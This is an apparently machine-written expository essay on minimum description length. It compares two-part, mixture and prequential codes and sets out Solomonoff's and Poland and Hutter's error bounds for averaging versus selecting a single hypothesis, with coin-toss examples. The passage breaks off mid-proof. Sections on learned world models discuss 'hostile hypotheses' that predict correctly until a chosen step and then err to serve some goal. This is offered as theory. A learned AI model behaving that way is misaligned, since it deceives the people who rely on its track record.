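# Two-part codes, Bayesian mixture codes and the stability of learned world models

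## Codes, mixtures and learners that keep one hypothesis

Minimum description length (MDL) is a principle of statistical inference which holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest complete description of them. A description is a string of bits from which a receiver could rebuild the data exactly. The principle applies to learning because any regularity that helps predict data also helps compress them. The statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL under that name in 1978, according to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019). Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction had already tied learning to short programs in the 1960s.

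A learner can compress its data in two ways. It can pick one hypothesis, meaning a probability distribution over data sequences (or over outputs given inputs), and code the data with that. Or it can use a weighted sum of the probabilities that all its hypotheses assign to the data. Most machine-learning systems seem to work the first way, since training ends with one setting of the parameters and the system predicts with that alone. Such a system is called a point-estimate learner. The second way has the best guarantees. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) proved error bounds for the first way that are exponentially worse than those for the second.

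### Why a code length is a negative log probability

In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another. This lets a receiver split a stream of 0s and 1s into codewords without ambiguity, even when the sender leaves no gaps between them. The codewords 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code, but 0, 01 and 11 do not, because 0 is the beginning of 01.

Short codewords are in limited supply. Imagine a stream of random bits from a fair coin. The chance that it begins with a particular codeword of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), and it can begin with at most one codeword, because no codeword begins another. The chances therefore sum to at most 1:

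Σ 2^(−ℓ(x)) ≤ 1, summing over all messages x.

This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, given any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can build a prefix code by assigning codewords from the shortest length to the longest. This works because each codeword of length ℓ rules out only a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the strings of any greater length.

A code length ℓ thus corresponds to a probability 2^(−ℓ), and a probability p corresponds to a code length of −log₂ p bits. If the data come from a distribution P, the lengths −log₂ P(x) give the shortest average length. Code lengths that correspond to another distribution Q are longer on average by Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) bits, which is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P. Real codewords have whole numbers of bits, but rounding adds at most one bit, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*.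 A sender who codes a long sequence as a single message adds that bit only once, so the theory allows fractional lengths.

The same conversion works for hypotheses. Before seeing any data, a learner gives each hypothesis h a prior weight w(h), and the weights sum to at most 1. A weight w corresponds to a description length of log₂(1/w) bits, so a hypothesis with weight 1/2 has a description length of 1 bit, and one with weight 1/4 has a description length of 2 bits. In this framework, a simple hypothesis is one with a large prior weight. The Kraft inequality does not determine which hypotheses should have large weights.

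### Three codes for a hundred coin tosses

Suppose a learner sees a particular sequence of 100 coin tosses with 60 heads. It has three hypotheses, under which the coin lands heads with probability 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, independently on each toss. Their prior weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the codewords 0, 10 and 11 identify them without wasting any bits. A hypothesis with heads probability θ assigns the sequence probability θ⁶⁰(1−θ)⁴⁰, whatever the order of the tosses.

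| Probability of heads | Prior weight | Bits to name the hypothesis | Bits to code the tosses | Total bits | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1 | 100.0 | 101.0 | 0.195 |
| 0.6 | 1/4 | 2 | 97.1 | 99.1 | 0.729 |
| 0.7 | 1/4 | 2 | 100.4 | 102.4 | 0.076 |

The sender cannot skip naming the hypothesis and use whichever one fits best to send the data in 97.1 bits, because the receiver would not know which hypothesis to decode with. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* uses a similar set of coins to show that no code can match the best-fitting hypothesis on every sequence. For a single toss, the highest probability that any of the hypotheses gives is 0.7 for heads and 0.5 for tails. These add up to 1.2, and the Kraft inequality allows a total of at most 1.

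The **two-part code** pays for the name. Writing h(x) for the probability that hypothesis h gives the sequence x, its length is

L_two-part(x) = min over h of [ log₂(1/w(h)) + log₂(1/h(x)) ].

For the coin this is 99.1 bits, with 0.6 as the chosen hypothesis. The fair coin takes fewer bits to name, but the data then take almost three more bits to encode. The bits needed to name a hypothesis stay fixed as the tosses accumulate, while the bits needed to encode the tosses grow in proportion to their number. With enough data, then, if two hypotheses predict differently at a steady rate, the one that fits better gives the shorter total code.

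The **mixture code** names no hypothesis. It uses the weighted sum of all the probabilities:

m(x) = Σ w(h) h(x), summing over h, with length L_mix(x) = log₂(1/m(x)).

The mixture takes about 98.6 bits. It is never longer than the two-part code, because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as its largest term:

m(x) = Σ w(h) h(x) ≥ max w(h) h(x), hence L_mix(x) ≤ L_two-part(x).

The inequality is strict whenever two or more hypotheses give the data a positive probability. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of h, its weight after seeing the data, is w(h)h(x)/m(x). The mixture code is therefore shorter by log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the posterior probability of the hypothesis the two-part code chooses. Here that is log₂(1/0.729), or 0.46 bits. If a thousand hypotheses of equal weight fitted the data equally well, and all others fitted far worse, the saving would be about ten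 bits. The two-part code wastes these bits because it reserves a separate codeword for the same sequence under every hypothesis but uses only the shortest.

The **prequential code** avoids describing a hypothesis in another way. The sender codes each item with a predictor trained on the items before it, and the receiver, who has already decoded those items, trains the same predictor. If pₜ is the predictor trained on the first t−1 items, then

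L_preq(x) = Σ log₂(1/pₜ(xₜ)), summing over t.

For coins, Grünwald and Roos suggest predicting heads with probability (heads so far + ½)/(tosses so far + 1). This gives 0.5 before the first toss and 0.75 after a single head. Encoding the 100 tosses this way takes about 100.7 bits. This predictor has to estimate the bias from the tosses alone, whereas the other two codes started with a short list of biases that happened to include 0.6.

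The excess over the best fit in hindsight is called the regret, and here it is about 3.65 bits. For well-behaved families with k adjustable parameters, Grünwald and Roos give the regret after n observations as (k/2) log₂ n plus a constant. The formula applies to mixture codes, suitably discretised two-part codes and, on average, prequential codes. With one parameter and 100 tosses, the leading term is 3.3 bits. The codes can therefore be very close in length, and we cannot learn much from their lengths alone about how differently the learners behind them predict.

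For a neural network, the prequential scheme means training on a first block of data, using the trained network to code the labels of the next block, then training again on both. Yang and colleagues point out that the sender never transmits the weights. The receiver recovers the final network by rerunning the agreed training procedure on the decoded labels. The term "prequential" does not specify the kind of predictor. A mixture code is also prequential, because m(x) factors into the mixture's successive predictions.

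### Selection and averaging

Codes become predictors when the learner asks about the next symbol. Selection means predicting with the hypothesis that the two-part code chooses, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis because it has the highest posterior probability. Averaging means predicting with every hypothesis, each weighted by its posterior probability. After the 100 tosses selection predicts heads with probability 0.60. Averaging gives

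0.195 × 0.5 + 0.729 × 0.6 + 0.076 × 0.7 ≈ 0.588,

a little lower because the fair coin still holds about a fifth of the posterior.

Poland and Hutter separate two forms of selection. In static selection, the learner chooses a hypothesis once on the data so far and reads its prediction off that hypothesis. In dynamic selection, the learner chooses again for each possible next symbol. It appends the symbol to the data, finds the best hypothesis for the longer sequence, and compares the result with the best for the original one. Writing r(x) for the largest value of w(h)h(x) and h* for the hypothesis that attains it,

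static: probability of a after x = h*(xa)/h*(x)

dynamic: probability of a after x = r(xa)/r(x).

After 100 tosses, static and dynamic selection agree because one more toss cannot change the fact that the 0.6 hypothesis has the highest weight. Early on they can differ a good deal. Suppose the first two tosses are heads. The fair coin has a weight of ½ × 0.5² = 0.125, just above the 0.7 coin's ¼ × 0.7² = 0.1225, so static selection predicts heads with probability 0.5. After a third head, the 0.7 coin would have the highest weight, 0.08575, so dynamic selection gives heads 0.08575/0.125 = 0.686. After a tail, the fair coin would still have the highest weight, so dynamic selection gives tails 0.5. These two values add up to more than 1, so the learner has to rescale them, which gives heads a probability of about 0.58, compared with 0.60 from averaging.

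Dynamic selection thus imitates averaging more closely, but it needs a new search for every symbol that might come next. Static selection needs only one search, and Poland and Hutter describe it as omnipresent in machine learning. Their example is a neural network trained with suitable regularisation (a penalty against overfitting). Training searches a class of distributions for the one that best balances fit against the penalty, and the resulting network then makes all the predictions. They add that some regularisation methods are based on other theory and do not fit this description.

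### Regularised training as a two-part code

The correspondence is easiest to see when sender and receiver both hold the inputs X and the sender has only the labels Y to transmit. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, write the two-part length for a network with weights θ and prior α as

L(Y | X; θ) = −log₂ α(θ) − log₂ p(Y | X; θ).

The first term is a penalty on the weights, and the second is the usual training loss, the cross-entropy summed over the data. Minimising their sum gives the MAP estimate.

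Weight decay, the most common penalty, adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the standard interpretation of this penalty as a Gaussian prior centred on zero with the same spread in every direction. If that prior has variance σ², the negative natural logarithm of its density is ‖θ‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so λ = 1/(2σ²) for a loss summed in natural-log units. Stronger decay therefore means a narrower prior. A weight three standard deviations from zero takes 4.5 natural-log units, or about 6.5 bits, more to encode than a weight of zero. Sending a real-valued weight exactly would take infinitely many bits, so the code must round weights to a grid. A fixed grid adds the same number of bits for every setting of the weights, so it does not change which setting has the shortest total code.

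The analogy is less tidy than this suggests, partly because large networks usually train with decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly at each step and leaves the loss unchanged. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, observes that this breaks the classical Bayesian interpretation. Training still favours small weights, but one can no longer simply read a prior off the loss.

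Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, argue that a small weight is not necessarily a simple one, because its later digits can carry a lot of information. The weight 0.1 is the fraction 1/10, while the smaller 0.02234 is 1117/50,000, which takes longer to write down. They compared penalties on six small artificial languages, starting from recurrent networks that already solved each task. A genetic algorithm then mutated the networks and kept those with the best scores.

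On strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, penalizing the network's actual encoding length left the network at 139 bits, with test loss 0.1% from the optimum. Under a squared-weight penalty, the network grew to 600 bits. It fitted the training strings better than the true distribution does, but its test loss was 11.4% above the optimum. On a toy fragment of English, test loss was 2.0% from the optimum with the encoding-length penalty and 21.0% with the squared-weight penalty.

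Those numbers probably overstate the case against weight decay. Several of the starting networks came from earlier searches that used the encoding-length penalty, which biases the comparison in its favour. And when Abudy and colleagues let the algorithm change only the weights, the squared penalty's gap on the a's and b's fell to 0.1%, so much of the damage had come from letting the algorithm add parts to the network. They could not test the encoding-length penalty with gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all real networks, because the penalty is not differentiable. The squared penalty still pulled networks away from the correct solutions under gradient descent, which shows that a regularised loss can be a two-part code with a poor prior.

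Musat's result for looped transformers, which apply the same block of computation repeatedly, points the other way. When weights are stored at a fixed precision, the smallest weight norm needed to compute a function grows like K/log₂ K, where K is the length in bits of the function's shortest program. In that setting, the network with the smallest weight norm is approximately the one with the shortest program. But the theorem covers only the global optimum of training, and training may not reach it. Shaw and colleagues built a penalty designed to favour short programs. It favoured a simple solution they had constructed by hand, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find such a solution.

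So a trained network is, to a fair first approximation, a static selector, although its prior is partly unknown and its search may stop well short of the minimum. Weight penalties are one candidate for the prior. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) offers another by deriving code lengths from the volume of parameter space that a hypothesis occupies.

### What a learner might be left holding

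A learner's world model is its internal representation of the process that generates its data, provided it uses that representation to predict. A point-estimate learner keeps only one setting of its parameters, so its world model is whatever that setting contains.

A learning problem is realizable if the learner's list of hypotheses includes the true source of the data, and misspecified otherwise. The coin problem is realizable if the coin lands heads with probability 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. It is misspecified if the probability is 0.65, or if each toss depends on the last. Poland and Hutter prove their main results for the realizable case and warn that MDL can fail dramatically when the problem is misspecified. If the list includes every computable process, realizability is a very weak assumption, but no one can carry out the learner's computation.

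A hypothesis with an excellent record may still be unreliable. A brittle hypothesis fits the training data but fails when the inputs change modestly. For example, a network may add short numbers correctly but get long ones wrong. A hostile hypothesis predicts well until a chosen moment, then makes errors that serve some goal.

The coin example shows why the record alone cannot rule such things out. We can add a hypothesis on which heads has probability 0.6 for the first 100 tosses and 0.01 from then on. It codes the 100 tosses in 97.1 bits, exactly as the plain 0.6 hypothesis does, so the posterior odds between the two equal the prior odds. If the switching hypothesis takes ten more bits to describe, its posterior weight is 1/1024 that of the plain one. Selection then ignores it, and averaging gives it very little influence. If it had the shorter description instead, selection would use its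 predictions alone, and averaging would give them most of the weight.

There are four answers to the question of what a learner loses by keeping a single hypothesis, and whether the loss makes its world model less accurate, less stable or more dangerous. The first is that averaging is needed, because a learner that has discarded every rival has no alternative left when its chosen hypothesis goes wrong. The second is that selection suffices if the prior gives the truth, or something close to it, enough weight to be selected early. The third is that the prior is dangerous either way, because hostile hypotheses with short descriptions would dominate an average as surely as they would be selected. The fourth is that trained networks do not fit the division, because a single setting of the weights may itself behave like an average over many hypotheses.

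## Why averaging can learn exponentially faster than selection

The strongest argument for averaging is a theorem Ray Solomonoff published in 1978. It puts a finite, usually small limit on a mixture's total error over an endless sequence of predictions. Poland and Hutter proved exponentially larger limits for selection and found cases in which selection makes that much error.

Both results assume the problem is realizable. Call the true source μ and its prior weight w. After data x, a predictor p gives each possible next symbol a the probability p(a|x), and its squared error at that step is the sum of (μ(a|x) − p(a|x))² over all symbols. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and the predictor gives 0.588, the squared error is 2 × 0.012², or about 0.0003. The cumulative error is the expected total of these squared errors over all steps when the sequence is drawn from μ.

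### Solomonoff's bound

For the mixture m, Solomonoff's theorem gives

cumulative error ≤ ln(1/w).

This limit is 0.69 times the description length of the truth in bits. In the hundred-toss example, the 0.6 coin had weight 1/4, so if that coin is the true one, averaging makes a total error of at most ln 4, or 1.39, however many tosses there are. If the truth takes 20 bits to describe, the limit is 13.9.

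The proof starts from the fact that squared error never exceeds relative entropy, Σ μ(a) ln(μ(a)/p(a)), which is the expected extra code length from using the wrong distribution, here in nats. For two symbols, we can show this by comparing derivatives. Let u be the true probability of heads and v the predicted one, so that the squared error is 2(u−v)². As v changes, the relative entropy has slope (v−u)/(v(1−v)) and the squared error has slope 4(v−u). Both quantities are zero at v = u, and since v(1−v) is at most 1/4, the relative entropy grows at least as fast as the squared error when v moves away from u in either direction.

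It remains to add up the relative entropies. At each step, the expected relative entropy is the expected value of ln(μ(a|x)/m(a|x)) for the symbol a that actually occurs. The logarithms of successive predictions add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. If the prior weights sum to 1, the total after n steps is therefore

E ln( μ(x₁…xₙ) / m(x₁…xₙ) ).

The mixture is a sum, and one of its terms is wμ(x₁…xₙ), so m(x₁…xₙ) ≥ wμ(x₁…xₙ) for every sequence. This property is called dominance. It implies that the ratio inside the logarithm is at most 1/w, so the total is at most ln(1/w) for every n, and the theorem follows.

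The mixture code is never more than log₂(1/w) bits longer than the code based on the true model, where w is the prior weight the mixture gives that model. Every wrong prediction adds to this excess length, so once the excess reaches the limit, the mixture can make no further errors.

Because the expected sum is finite, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Large errors are also rare, because the expected number of steps at which a prediction misses by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε². With a 20-bit truth, averaging misses by more than 0.1 on at most about 1,390 steps in expectation. The bound does not determine which steps these are, and some may come late.

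That matters to someone who starts relying on the predictor halfway through. For a list of hypotheses, one can rerun the proof from that point, replacing the prior weight of the truth with its posterior weight. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov and Hutter, 2005) treats hypotheses that are computer programs. It bounds the remaining error by a version of the complexity of the truth given the data so far, plus a term for how untypical those data are of their source. The complexity term can only fall as the data grow longer.

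### Where selection loses the logarithm

Like the mixture code, the two-part code is at most log₂(1/w) bits longer than the code of someone who knew the truth, because it can always name the truth using log₂(1/w) bits. The proof for the mixture code nearly works for the two-part code too, but it fails at the step that turns code lengths into predictions.

In *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, Poland and Hutter prove these limits on cumulative error:

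| Predictor | Limit on cumulative error | Limit for a 20-bit truth |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | ln(1/w) | 13.9 |
| Dynamic selection, rescaled to sum to 1 | 1/w + ln(1/w) | about 1.05 million |
| Dynamic selection, not rescaled | 8/w | about 8.4 million |
| Static selection | 21/w | about 22 million |

The result for rescaled dynamic selection is the one to prove, since the others build on it. As before, r(x) is the largest value of w(h)h(x) over all hypotheses. The rescaled prediction for symbol a is r(xa) divided by the sum of r(xb) over all possible next symbols b. If a is the symbol that occurs, the logarithm of the true probability over the predicted one splits into two parts:

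ln( μ(a|x) r(x) / r(xa) ) + ln( Σ r(xb) / r(x) ).

The first part behaves as it did for the mixture. When we sum it over n steps, the intermediate values of r cancel, leaving at most ln( μ(x₁…xₙ) / r(x₁…xₙ) ). This is at most ln(1/w), because r is a maximum over terms that include wμ.

The second part comes from the rescaling. For a mixture of ordinary probability distributions it is zero, because the values m(xb) add up to m(x). The values r(xb) add up to at least r(x), and usually more, because the current winner alone would contribute r(x) in total. The sum is larger if another hypothesis would win after some symbol b, as happened after two heads in the coin example.

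To bound this part, use ln u ≤ u − 1 and write out the expectation over all strings x of length t−1:

Σ μ(x) · [ Σ r(xb) − r(x) ] / r(x) ≤ (1/w) · Σ [ Σ r(xb) − r(x) ].

The factor 1/w appears here because the inequality replaces μ(x)/r(x) with its largest possible value. In the first part the same ratio was inside a logarithm, but here it multiplies everything.

Let R(t) be the sum of r(x) over all strings of length t. The right-hand side is (1/w)(R(t) − R(t−1)), and summing over n steps leaves (1/w)(R(n) − R(0)). Since r never exceeds m, R(n) is at most 1. The second part therefore sums to at most 1/w, and the whole error to at most 1/w + ln(1/w).

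The proof also hints at what a bad case must look like. R can grow by at most 1 in total, so the growth has to occur on strings that the true source is very likely to produce, and the true source must have a tiny prior weight. A source that produces only one sequence meets the first condition perfectly.

Poland and Hutter get from rescaled dynamic selection to static selection by bounding the distance between successive variants and applying the triangle inequality. The constant 21 is (√8 + √3)² rounded up, so it probably overstates the error. They also cannot use relative entropy to measure the error of static selection. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, a fair coin and a coin that always lands tails, and the coin is actually fair. If the first toss is tails, static selection picks the second hypothesis and gives heads a probability of zero. The relative entropy is then infinite,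 although the squared error is only 1/2.

*Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) extends these results from bare sequences to data with inputs, which any mechanism may generate, and real-valued outputs. It replaces squared error with a related measure, the Hellinger distance, and again gets ln(1/w) for averaging and 21/w for static selection. With Gaussian noise of known variance σ², static selection is penalised least squares, which chooses the function with the smallest sum of squared residuals plus 2σ² ln(1/w).

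These theorems are about predictions and do not guarantee recovery of the true parameters, which can be impossible. Poland and Hutter point out that swapping two hidden units in the same layer of a neural network does not change what the network computes, so no amount of data could tell the two settings apart. The bounds also hold when the selected hypothesis never stops changing.

### A thousand rivals that each fail once

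A large upper limit on the error proves little by itself, since the real error might be far smaller. Poland and Hutter's *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, an earlier version of the same work, gives an example where it is not.

Suppose the true source produces only 1s, and there are N hypotheses, each with weight 1/N. One is true. Each of the other N−1 predicts 1s before a particular step and 0s from that step on. The first of these rivals starts predicting 0s at step 1, the second at step 2, and so on. They can also be read as hostile hypotheses that predict correctly until a chosen step. Every hypothesis assigns probability 1 to its predictions, so each step refutes exactly one rival, and only the true hypothesis is left after N−1 steps.

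Take N = 1,024, so that each hypothesis has a description length of 10 bits. At step t, 1,025 − t hypotheses have survived, and just one of them predicts a 0. Averaging therefore gives the 0 a probability of 1/(1,025 − t). That is about a thousandth at the start. It rises to 1/2 at step 1,023, when only the truth and the last rival remain. The cumulative error is

2 × (1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/1,024²) ≈ 1.29,

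against a limit of ln 1,024, or 6.93. Two thirds of this error comes in the last three steps. The example thus also shows how a mixture can become less sure of a correct prediction as evidence for it accumulates.

Dynamic selection compares the best hypothesis for each continuation. The best hypothesis for a 1 is the truth, and the best for a 0 is the rival that predicts a 0 at this step. Both fit perfectly and have weight 1/1,024. The hundreds of other survivors that also predict a 1 do not count, because selection uses only the largest term. After rescaling, dynamic selection therefore gives each symbol a probability of 1/2 at every one of the 1,023 steps. The squared error is 1/2 per step and 511.5 in total, about 400 times the error of averaging.

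Static selection depends on how the learner breaks ties, since all surviving hypotheses fit the data equally well. Suppose the hypothesis about to fail always has very slightly more weight than the others. Static selection then wrongly predicts a 0 with certainty at every step. Each step adds a squared error of 2, for a total of 2,046.

| Predictor | Probability of a 0 at step t | Cumulative error |
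|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1/(1,025 − t) | 1.29 |
| Dynamic selection, rescaled | 1/2 | 511.5 |
| Static selection, next to fail ranked first | 1 | 2,046 |
| Static selection, ranked at random | 1 or 0 | 13.0 on average |
| Static selection, truth ranked first | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show how much the worst case depends on an unlucky order. If the tiny weight differences are random, the top-ranked survivor is the one about to fail with probability 1/(1,025 − t). Static selection then makes about 6.5 mistakes on average, for an error of 13. If the truth has even slightly more weight than every rival, static selection makes no mistakes. The truth would have more weight in most description languages, since "ones forever" is shorter than "ones until step 700, then zeros".

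Small changes in weight do not help dynamic selection. It predicts close to 1/2 whichever hypothesis is slightly ahead, because for each symbol it considers only the hypothesis that supports it most strongly and ignores how many others support it too. This is a little surprising, since dynamic selection was supposed to be the better imitation of averaging. It does well here only if the true hypothesis has many times the weight of its rivals.

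### Symbols that did not occur

The same example shows why it is not enough to predict well on the symbols that actually occur. Before rescaling, dynamic selection gives the next 1 a value of r(x1)/r(x) = 1, which is exactly right at every step. But it also gives the next 0 a value of 1, when the correct value is 0.

On-sequence convergence means that the predictions converge for the symbols that occur, and off-sequence convergence means that they converge for the alternatives. A short argument with martingales, which are random quantities whose expected next value equals their present one, proves on-sequence convergence for dynamic selection with probability 1. Poland and Hutter left that argument out of their earlier version because it gives no rate of convergence and does not prove off-sequence convergence, which prediction requires. On-sequence convergence is a weak property, because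 in a deterministic world even a predictor that assigns the value 1 to every symbol, whatever the data, has perfect on-sequence accuracy.

A mixture cannot go wrong in this way, because its probabilities for the next symbol sum to 1. If it gives the true next symbol a probability of 0.99, the alternatives together have at most 0.01. Static selection with ordinary probability distributions has the same protection, although its probabilities for the true symbol and the alternatives may both be wrong.

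The off-sequence values matter for decisions because a choice depends on what would happen under each outcome. Suppose that, in the example with 1,024 hypotheses, a 0 would cause a loss of 1 unless the learner has taken a precaution, which itself adds a loss of 0.1. A learner that knew the true hypothesis would never take the precaution. A learner that averages takes it only when the probability of a 0 is above 0.1, which happens in the last eight steps, so its total loss is 0.8. Rescaled dynamic selection assigns probability 1/2 to a 0 at all 1,023 steps, so a learner that uses it takes the precaution every time and loses 102.3 in total. A 0 never occurs, so all of selection's loss comes from overestimating its probability.

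Poland and Hutter turn their error bounds into a general guarantee for such decisions, for two symbols and any losses between 0 and 1 that the learner knows in advance. If a learner who knew the truth would expect to lose L in total, selection expects to lose at most

L + 2√(2cL/w) + 2c/w,

where c is 2 for rescaled dynamic selection, 8 without rescaling, and 21 for static selection. The average excess per step therefore shrinks to zero. But a decision-maker might wait a very long time for that. Poland and Hutter themselves say the direct practical relevance is limited, because 1/w may be huge.

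### The single shortest program

In an extreme form of selection, every computer program is a hypothesis with a definite output, and the learner relies on the shortest program alone. Hutter (2005) studies this case in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

A universal machine can imitate any other computer when given a suitable program. For a fixed universal machine, Solomonoff's predictor M gives a string x the sum of 2^(−length) over all minimal programs whose output starts with x. Hutter's alternative, m*, keeps only the largest term, 2^(−Km(x)), where Km(x) is the length of the shortest such program. Both predict the next symbol by dividing the value for the longer string by the value for the shorter one. Their code lengths are very close, differing by at most about twice the logarithm of Km(x), plus a constant.

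For a computable deterministic sequence, m* does very well on-sequence. Its value for the symbol that occurs differs from 1 at most as many times as there are bits in the shortest program for the whole sequence. This is because Km is a whole number that never decreases as the string grows, and it rises by at least one bit with each imperfect prediction. If a 500-bit program generates the sequence, m* makes at most 500 imperfect predictions. Solomonoff's mixture does not have this bound on the number of imperfect predictions.

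Hutter also proves convergence off the sequence, but his general limit on the total value given to wrong symbols is 2^Km. For the 500-bit sequence, this does not rule out giving a wrong symbol the value 1 for 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. He gives another limit proportional to the cube of Km, but it contains a constant that is enormous on some machines.

To show this, he builds a machine that reads the first s bits of a program as a codeword. If they are all 0s, it prints 0s forever. If they are all 1s, it runs the rest of the program on an ordinary universal machine. Any other codeword stands for a number t, and the machine prints 0s until step t and then a 1. The programs for "zeros forever" and for "zeros until t" are therefore all s bits long. Suppose the true sequence is all 0s. At each of the first 2^s − 2 steps, m* gives the wrong symbol the value 1, while the values Solomonoff's mixture gives the wrong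 symbol add up to about 0.69s over the whole sequence. With s = 64, the total is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for m* and 44 for the mixture.

This is the earlier example with 0s and 1s exchanged, now inside a universal learner. The machine is contrived, but not absurdly so by the theory's usual standards, since any program for the ordinary machine needs only a 64-bit prefix to run on it. Hutter leaves open whether more natural machines avoid the problem.

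If the source is random, the predictions of m* may never converge to the true probabilities. Because Km is a whole number, the values of m* can only be 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the true probability of a 1 is always 3/8, the prediction is off by at least 1/8 at every step. Rescaling does not help, because the possible values for two symbols are then …, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, …, and the prediction for a source with probability 5/12 is always off by at least 1/12.

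These errors can also affect decisions. In one of Hutter's examples, the next symbol is 1 with probability 2/5, and the learner has three options. The first has a loss of 1 if the symbol is 1, the second has a loss of 2/3 if it is 0, and the third has a loss of 3/8 either way. The third is best, since the other two have an expected loss of 2/5. But a learner will prefer it only if it gives 1 a probability between 3/8 and 7/16, and m* never does. So the learner's expected loss is about 7% higher than necessary at every step, no matter how much data it sees. Hutter notes that this contradicts a corollary in Li and Vitányi's textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, according to which choosing the symbol with the highest m* is asymptotically as good as choosing by the true probabilities.

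This result does not show that two-part selection fails. A two-part code can choose a hypothesis such as "heads with probability 3/8" and leave the noise to the second part, whereas a deterministic program has to contain the outcome of every random event. Poland and Hutter's theorems guarantee that selection among probabilistic hypotheses converges in random worlds too. Hutter also says he does not suggest that m* fails on the sequences people meet in practice. But his result shows that a learner can compress almost as well as a mixture and still predict far worse.

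### When the extra error is spread thin

In the earlier examples with large errors, the hypotheses are deterministic and fail abruptly. Poland and Hutter show that selection can also accumulate a total error of order 1/w when every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias. In their example, the true coin is fair. The N rivals land heads with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before, and all N+1 coins have equal weights. The cumulative error of static selection is then at least (N − 4)/84, counting only the error in the probability of heads.

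For 1,023 rivals this comes to 12.1. By the same count, Solomonoff's theorem limits the error of averaging to half of ln 1,024, or 3.5. The gap widens quickly as coins are added. With about a million coins, selection has an error of at least 12,483, while averaging has an error of at most 6.9.

Poland and Hutter (2006) give the full proof in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*. With equal weights, selection picks the coin that best fits the share of heads so far. The k-th rival differs from the fair coin by 2^(−k−1). After n tosses, the share of heads typically strays from 1/2 by about 1/(2√n), so chance alone often makes the k-th rival look best until roughly 4^k tosses. While selected, it causes a squared error of 4^(−k)/4 per toss. The factors 4^k and 4^(−k) cancel, so each rival contributes about the same amount to the total error. Poland and Hutter show that this contribution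 is more than 1/84 for every k ≥ 5.

This also explains why the error does so little harm. The 1,023rd rival is selected only after about 4^1,023 tosses, a number with more than 600 digits, and by then its error is too small to notice. Poland and Hutter prove that the expected squared error at toss n shrinks at least as fast as (ln n)/n, and a refined argument bounds it by the description length of the truth in bits divided by n. With 1,024 coins and a million tosses, this bound is 10/1,000,000, so the selected probability is typically within about 0.003 of the truth. For independent tosses or other repeated draws from one distribution, the error at any one step thus depends on log₂(1/w), not on 1/w. Theorems for priors with light tails extend this rapid decay to such data in general.

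By contrast, when each rival predicts 1s until its own particular step, dynamic selection makes the same large error at every step until the last rival has failed, which takes 1/w − 1 steps. Poland and Hutter call this kind of error critical and the thinly spread kind tolerable. They doubt whether cumulative error is the right measure of speed, since it counts both alike. A total of 500 can come from a thousand large errors or from tiny errors spread over more coin tosses than anyone will ever make.

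## When a selected hypothesis predicts nearly as well as an average

Selection can predict nearly as well as averaging when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and every hypothesis treats them that way. If the learner counts every description length twice when it selects a hypothesis, its error after n observations is at most about twice the truth's description length divided by n. For a truth that takes 20 bits to describe, this limit is 27.7/n, which adds up to about 400 over a million observations. The corresponding limit from Poland and Hutter's general theorem for static selection is 22 million.

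### The index of resolvability

Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover introduced the quantity behind this result in 1991. For n independent observations from a source μ, their index of resolvability is

min over h of [ D(μ‖h) + (1/n) ln(1/w(h)) ].

Here D(μ‖h) is the relative entropy for a single observation, which is the extra code length from using h instead of μ. The second term is the description length of h divided by the number of observations, n. The index is the smallest sum of these two terms that someone who knew μ could have achieved by choosing h in advance. When n is small, the best compromise between fit and description length may be a crude hypothesis with a short description.

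The theorem uses a version of the index that counts the description length twice. Take the three coins from the hundred-toss example, whose description lengths are 1, 2 and 2 bits, and suppose the 0.6 coin is the true one. The fair coin then costs an extra 0.029 bits per toss and the 0.7 coin an extra 0.033. Adding twice the description length divided by n gives these values in bits:

| Tosses | Fair coin | 0.6 coin | 0.7 coin | Index |
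|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.129 | 0.200 | 0.233 | 0.129 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.073 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.004 | 0.037 | 0.004 |

The fair coin is the best compromise for up to 68 tosses, even though it is the wrong coin. After that, the index is 4/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

### The proof with a doubled penalty

Let the learner select the hypothesis ĥ that minimises 2 ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/h(x)). The theorem measures its error with the affinity A(h) = Σ √(μ(a)h(a)), summed over the possible values a of one observation. The affinity is 1 when h equals μ and smaller otherwise. The squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√μ(a) − √h(a))², equals 2(1 − A), which is never more than 2 ln(1/A). The theorem is

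E[ 2 ln(1/A(ĥ)) ] ≤ min over h of [ D(μ‖h) + (2/n) ln(1/w(h)) ].

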